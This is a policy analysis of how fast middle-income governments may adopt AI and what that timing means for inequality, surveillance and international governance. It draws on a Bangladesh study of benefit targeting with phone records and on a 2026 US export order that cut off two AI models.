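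Forecasts of AI use in benefit decisions will be the hardest to score, because governments have the least reason to publicise it. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) finds that most countries promise transparency about algorithms but few have formal standards for it, and that even governments' internal lists of their AI systems are limited. Researchers could instead count court cases in which people challenge an automated refusal. These cases would lag behind adoption and miss systems that work well, but governments cannot easily keep lawsuits secret.

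## What the timing implies for inequality and international governance

The forecast's ranges run from fast to slow adoption. In its central estimates, officials use chatbots informally years before their institutions make AI routine. Each of these three timings would affect inequality and international governance, but how seriously depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### What a state loses by waiting

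The argument that slow adoption widens the gap between rich and middle-income states has three premises:

1. Routine use of AI makes a tax office or a court noticeably better at its work.
2. Rich countries reach routine use several years earlier.
3. Their lead lasts, or grows, even after the others adopt.

There is fair evidence for the lag, which was four to five years among tax authorities. The evidence that AI improves public agencies is weaker, because most governments have not measured its effects.

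The effect of timing on inequality between countries depends most on whether early adopters keep their lead. If AI lets a tax authority collect 2% more revenue each year, a country that adopts it five years late loses a tenth of one year's revenue and then catches up. That loss is serious, but it does not grow. The gap would keep growing only if early use made later use more productive, for example because staff learn, records get cleaner, or the extra revenue pays for the next system. This is plausible, and Comin and Mestieri did find a widening gap in how intensively countries used earlier technologies, but their finding does not show that late arrival was the cause.

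Waiting also has advantages, because later buyers often pay less for better tools. In a simple version of the choice, a government that could buy a system this year or next should buy now if

B > C₀ − C₁/(1 + r)

Whether a government should buy an AI system now or wait a year depends on the value of a year's use, the cost now, the cost next year, and the interest rate. Suppose a system costs $10 million now, the cost falls by 20% a year, and the government borrows at 8%. Waiting a year saves about $2.6 million in present value, so the government should buy now only if a year's use is worth more than that.

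But the model is only part of the cost. If $7 million of the $10 million goes on training, connecting databases and checking old records, and those costs do not fall, waiting saves only about $1.3 million. A government can therefore sensibly delay buying a model while it works on these slower tasks. Some of them may also become cheaper with time. An agency that waited until 2025 to digitise a printed archive could have done so for cents per page instead of dollars.

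A tax office also has to keep up with its own taxpayers, many of whom already use chatbots. Large firms can use AI to search for gaps in the tax code or to write long objections to every assessment. If they do, a tax office that waits until the late 2030s could lose revenue even if no foreign government were ahead of it.

### Whom early automation leaves out

Fast adoption could also worsen inequality within a country. Governments may first automate decisions about who is eligible for benefits in places where household surveys are scarce and expensive. The automated method may miss more poor households than a survey would, and those households may have no practical way to correct the mistake.

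The best evidence on how many households such a method misses comes from southern Bangladesh. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) studied a programme that the charity GiveDirectly designed for the poorest 21% of households in three sub-districts. They recorded the spending of 5,006 households in detail and used it to define who was really poor. With the households' consent, they obtained phone records from all four mobile operators and turned them into 1,578 measures, such as how often people topped up their credit, how many contacts they had and how they moved between phone masts. They trained a model to predict spending from these measures on three-quarters of the households, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

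| Method | Share of the poorest households found |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test, a survey of 45 household traits | 52% |
| Index of household assets alone | 40% |
| Phone records | 32% |
| Ranking by neighbours at a public meeting | 26% |
| Random choice | 21% |

In a programme that screened 100,000 households and had 21,000 places, the phone method would find about 6,700 of the 21,000 poorest and the proxy means test about 10,900. Choosing the phone method would therefore leave out about 4,200 more of the poorest households. The World Bank's 2026 report describes the phone model's error rate as "about 20 percent higher", which understates the difference. The phone model missed 68% of the poorest households and the proxy means test missed 48%. That is a gap of 20 percentage points, but it means the phone model missed about 40% more households.

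The phone model ranked households without phones last, but they made up only 4% of the sample and were not poorer on average. Among households with phones, it tended to choose those that made fewer calls, sent fewer texts and had fewer social connections. Neighbours chose widowed people more often than either the phone model or the proxy means test did. They may know about a recent death or illness that neither records nor surveys capture, or they may think such households deserve help even if they spend as much as others.

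The main argument for phone data is cost. GiveDirectly's programme had about $5 million. Screening by survey would have cost about $178,000, leaving $229 for each chosen household, while screening by phone would have cost about $47,000, leaving $236. Aiken and colleagues estimated the benefit of each method, assuming that a dollar is worth much more to a poorer household. The survey achieved 58.5% of the gain from perfect targeting, and the phone method 45.1%. In Togo, the phone method did slightly better, at 68.1% to 65.7%, because surveys there cost more per household and phone records were more accurate.

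The better targeting method depends on the budget per household screened. If a survey costs $4 per household, the median in published studies, phone data do better in Bangladesh for any programme with less than $15 per household screened. The government's large cash programmes there have budgets of $10–300 million and are supposed to screen all 41 million households, which leaves between $0.24 and $7.30 for each. On these figures, phone data would do more good in all of them, despite being less accurate. Across countries, phone data would be the better choice for up to 30% of social assistance programmes.

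That calculation assumes that each programme pays for its own survey. Surveying 41 million households at $4 each costs $164 million, but if ten programmes shared one registry, each would pay about $16 million. A government with a shared registry, such as Brazil's, therefore has much less reason to rely on phone data. The study also did not test how quickly any method goes out of date, and a registry that staff rarely update could lose much of its advantage.

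Mistakes are more harmful if people cannot contest them. In one case that the World Bank describes, a government's AI system denied subsidised grain to a 67-year-old widow because it confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar exclusions. A clerk who listened to her could have corrected the error in minutes. But of 121 economies in one of the Bank's databases, only 43 require that people be told when a decision about them is automated. In the others, a family may not know that its claim was refused automatically. Strict checks without AI can also wrongly exclude people, as fingerprint checks did in Jharkhand.

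Existing targeting methods are often poor too. Aiken and colleagues cite an older review that found a quarter of poverty-targeted programmes in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones. Early automation is therefore most likely to increase inequality where it replaces a working survey or removes the official who could correct a mistake. It could reduce inequality where the alternative is patronage or no payment at all, especially in an emergency.

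### Surveillance can come first

Police may adopt AI quickly even where welfare offices adopt it slowly. A camera network produces its own data, so it does not have to wait for clean case files as benefits systems do. It also does not depend on people applying, and a security service can often avoid explaining how it works.

Carnegie's AI Global Surveillance Index, which the World Bank cites, found at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance in 2019, before most governments had used a chatbot. In Brazil, the research project O Panóptico has mapped 535 public security projects that use facial recognition. Research that the Bank cites also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition after unrest, and that the technology reduced later unrest. The country count does not distinguish a few cameras at an airport from a national network, and some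 uses are legitimate, such as finding a missing child. Even so, these figures suggest that a country can adopt AI for surveillance early even if it is late to adopt AI that helps citizens.

Legal safeguards are weaker in many of these countries. About 73% of developing countries had data protection laws in 2026, compared with 98% of advanced economies, and countries at every income level fall short on enforcement. Some regulators have still intervened. In 2023, Senegal's data protection commission refused to let a company monitor its staff with facial recognition, and Kenya's commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a private project that scanned people's irises. But both cases involved companies, and it is harder for a regulator to stop the ministry that funds it.

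Fast adoption in welfare could also make surveillance easier, because phone records that reveal poverty also reveal whom people call and where they go. In the Bangladesh study, the operators' staff calculated the 1,578 measures, and neither the researchers nor the government received identifiable call records. A government could copy most of this design, but a programme that pays people has to connect each score to a person, so it cannot separate the data as completely. A legal ban on reusing the data for policing would therefore matter more in such a programme than it did in the study.

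AI can also help citizens watch the state. Transparency International Ukraine uses machine learning to flag suspicious public tenders, and its DOZORRO project has reviewed thousands of tenders since 2017. This requires the government to publish its tenders in a form that outsiders can analyse, which many middle-income governments do only in part.

### Officials ahead of their institutions

Under the central forecast, officials use AI years before their institutions organise its use. In the meantime, the state may depend on AI tools to help produce official acts without having evaluated them.

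There is good evidence of untested AI use in public institutions. Judges and teachers in several middle-income countries use chatbots without waiting for an official tool. Most of the low- and lower-middle-income governments in the World Bank's survey had at most basic monitoring of AI, and about ten of the 24 said that a lack of policies, frameworks or standards limited their own use of it.

It is hard to show that a chatbot's output shapes official decisions. An official who uses a chatbot to polish a letter still decides what the letter says. Colombia's Constitutional Court could examine a Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT only because the judgment included the chatbot's answers. If an official leaves no record, nobody can check whether they made the decision before or after seeing the chatbot's answer.

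Informal use can also make public services more unequal. Most Brazilian judges who use chatbots rely on free versions, but some pay for better ones. Judges can afford a subscription more easily than municipal clerks can, so people who deal with better-paid officials may get better service. A basic official licence for everyone would reduce this difference and cost much less than a system connected to case files.

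Officials in many ministries may also start to think alike. Experiments cited by the World Bank found that groups writing with the same model produce less varied text, and that strongly opinionated text from a model can shift its users' views. These effects were short-term, and nobody has established that they add up across a society. If they do, the risk would be greatest in countries where political stability depends on several groups keeping their own positions. Most of the chatbots used in those countries come from abroad.

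When officials use AI informally, their government has very little bargaining power with suppliers. A ministry with no contract has no right to advance notice when a supplier changes or withdraws a model, and the supplier may not even know how many officials use it. But staff who use free chatbots can switch to a rival the same day, while an agency whose system is connected to its database cannot. An American government order in June 2026 showed why this difference matters.

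### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models at the time. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including in the United States, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The US government had restricted exports of advanced chips for years, but this was the first time it had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

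Two weeks later, the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. In the meantime, OpenAI had confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the US government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The withdrawal seems to have done little immediate harm to users in middle-income countries. According to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI* (2026), technology leaders in India reported no direct impact but urged organisations to treat the order as a warning. Few public institutions had built anything on the two models, and similar ones were available elsewhere.

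An interruption does more damage the more an agency relies on AI, so fast adopters are more exposed than slow ones. Suppose that in 2035 a welfare agency uses one foreign model to prepare 5,000 decisions each working day. A repeat of the June withdrawal would leave it with a backlog of about 60,000 cases, unless it had kept enough trained staff to do the work by hand. An agency that adopts early can limit the risk by regularly testing a second model and rehearsing the switch.

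Observers disagree about whether the US government will intervene in model releases again. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it could be a one-off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The White House said it was balancing innovation and national security. But Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks of creating a voluntary oversight system, the government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, calls the result an emerging system of de facto licensing.

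Cody thinks the government found the restriction hard to sustain because comparable models were available elsewhere. If so, competition gives foreign buyers some protection, but only when the competing models come from different countries, because Washington can give the same order to every American company.

### Offers from Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments both want other countries to build on their companies' technology. More than 80% of the world's people live in developing countries, and each country that adopts one side's technology brings that side customers and helps spread its standards. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025, bundles chips, software and models for allies and partners. The companies it selects get faster reviews of export licences and priority access to federal credit. China's Digital Silk Road has financed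 networks, data centres and smart cities since 2015. By 2019, China had reportedly spent $79 billion on it.

The June order made American AI less appealing abroad. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the government could switch it off. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarized the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Chinese suppliers could benefit, but relying on them carries a similar risk. China has also restricted exports of rare earths and the technology to process them, although it suspended several of its latest measures until November 2026.

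Many governments cannot choose freely between these offers because they depend on one of the two powers for trade or defence. The World Bank compares the choice with an earlier one about genetically modified crops. Countries with closer ties to the European Union were more likely to ratify an international biosafety agreement early, while those closer to the United States were slower or did not support it. Similar ties may explain which countries have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain. Of the 14 signatories that the Bank lists besides the United States, only India and the Philippines are middle-income countries. Joining Pax Silica did not guarantee access to American models, because the June order covered all foreign nationals.

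Some governments respond by trying to build their own chips, data centres and models. The World Bank argues that this can become a trap, because countries that build separately lose the savings of a large market, and duplication raises costs for everyone. Such projects also carry political risks. Residents of Johor, the Malaysian state where data centres are growing fastest, have protested against them, and a government that has staked national pride on such a project cannot move it abroad as a company could.

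The World Bank instead recommends using several suppliers, open-weight models and common technical standards. Open-weight models are the most direct protection against a repeat of June 2026, because no foreign government can remotely switch off a copy that runs on a ministry's own server. The ministry could still lose access to newer versions, and it would probably need American chips to replace the server. But for a benefits agency, a weaker model that keeps working is a much better fallback than no model.

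### What the 2026 meetings delivered

Until recently, developing countries had almost no part in writing international rules for AI. A UN advisory body reviewed seven initiatives from outside the UN system, such as the OECD's AI principles. It found that seven rich countries were party to all of them and 118 countries, mostly developing ones, were party to none.

Regional groups had already set out what they wanted. In Cartagena in August 2024, 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries committed to coordinated action on the ethical and inclusive use of AI. In Kigali in April 2025, 49 African countries and the African Union called for safeguards to protect rights, dignity and the environment. These declarations are mostly strategic and non-binding, but they gave governments a common position to take into wider talks.

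The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in its series to be hosted by a developing country. India made wider access to AI resources one of the themes, and the summit's New Delhi Declaration received 89 signatures. Middle-income countries mainly gained influence over the agenda. A summit declaration does not oblige a country to share models or keep them available, and the American order came only four months later.

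The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel in August 2025. The Dialogue gives every government a seat, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel has 40 independent members from all five UN regions, and it released a preliminary report in July 2026. The report describes a dilemma familiar to governments in middle-income countries, which need evidence before making important decisions but may get it too late to act. The panel can give a small ministry a free and independent summary of the research, but neither body can compel a company or a powerful state to do anything.

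The Council of Europe's convention on AI is legally binding and open to countries outside Europe, and Mexico and Peru have signed it. It commits governments to keep AI compatible with human rights and democracy, but lets each decide how to apply the rules to private companies. It offers more protection against misuse by a country's own government than against losing access to a foreign model.

Middle-income countries that join such talks now can still influence the rules, but most of their agencies have little experience of AI. If they wait until AI is routine, they will know what goes wrong, but others will have written the standards. Only about a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries. Instead of waiting for national programmes to mature, governments could send delegations that include tax officials and judges who already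 use AI.

### Bargaining together and testing together

Middle-income governments could try to buy or negotiate as a group, because a single country has limited bargaining power. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Meta said it might leave the country. One country can evidently still win a change that costs a company little. The Philippines blocked Grok, an AI assistant, in January 2026 for producing sexual images without consent, and lifted the ban five days later after Grok's developer, xAI, improved the safeguards. A larger demand would be more credible from 15 countries, because leaving all of them would cost the company far more.

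Pooled bargaining with suppliers would not have prevented the events of June 2026, because Anthropic was obeying its own government. A group of buyers would have needed a promise from Washington, such as advance notice of any cut-off or an exemption for hospitals and welfare agencies. The list of approved organisations shows that exemptions are possible. But countries have unequal ties to the United States, and one that can get a good deal alone has less reason to stay in the group. The World Bank recommends coalitions but gives no example of one that has won better terms for AI.

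Shared testing is easier to organise because a result that one government publishes is still useful to the others if the group breaks up. It could also save a lot of money. Suppose 40 governments use the same three models, each model has two new versions a year, and a thorough test costs $500,000. Testing separately would take 240 tests a year and cost $120 million. Six shared tests would cost $3 million. Even if every government spent another $50,000 checking each version on its own tasks, the total would be $15 million.

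Governments can share tests of security, reading accuracy and whether a model reveals personal information, but they cannot share every test because a model's performance can differ between countries. A model that explains Mexican tax law well may explain Colombian tax law badly. The phone method found 50% of the poorest households in Togo but only 32% in Bangladesh, where the target group and the area were both smaller. The World Bank advises governments to validate any model on local data before using it and to repeat the check regularly. Sharing tests also carries a risk, since a flaw missed by one test could reach 40 governments at once.

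Nobody yet runs such a service for middle-income countries. The first national AI safety institutes were in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore, all rich countries. A cheaper starting point could be a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company tests a product together with the regulator. A study of six AI sandboxes, including ones in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Thailand, found them most useful for teaching regulators. Financial regulators' sandboxes have each cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million, so neighbouring countries could reasonably share one. They would need to pay for it themselves or through a development bank, because a testing body funded by suppliers would have a reason to pass their models.
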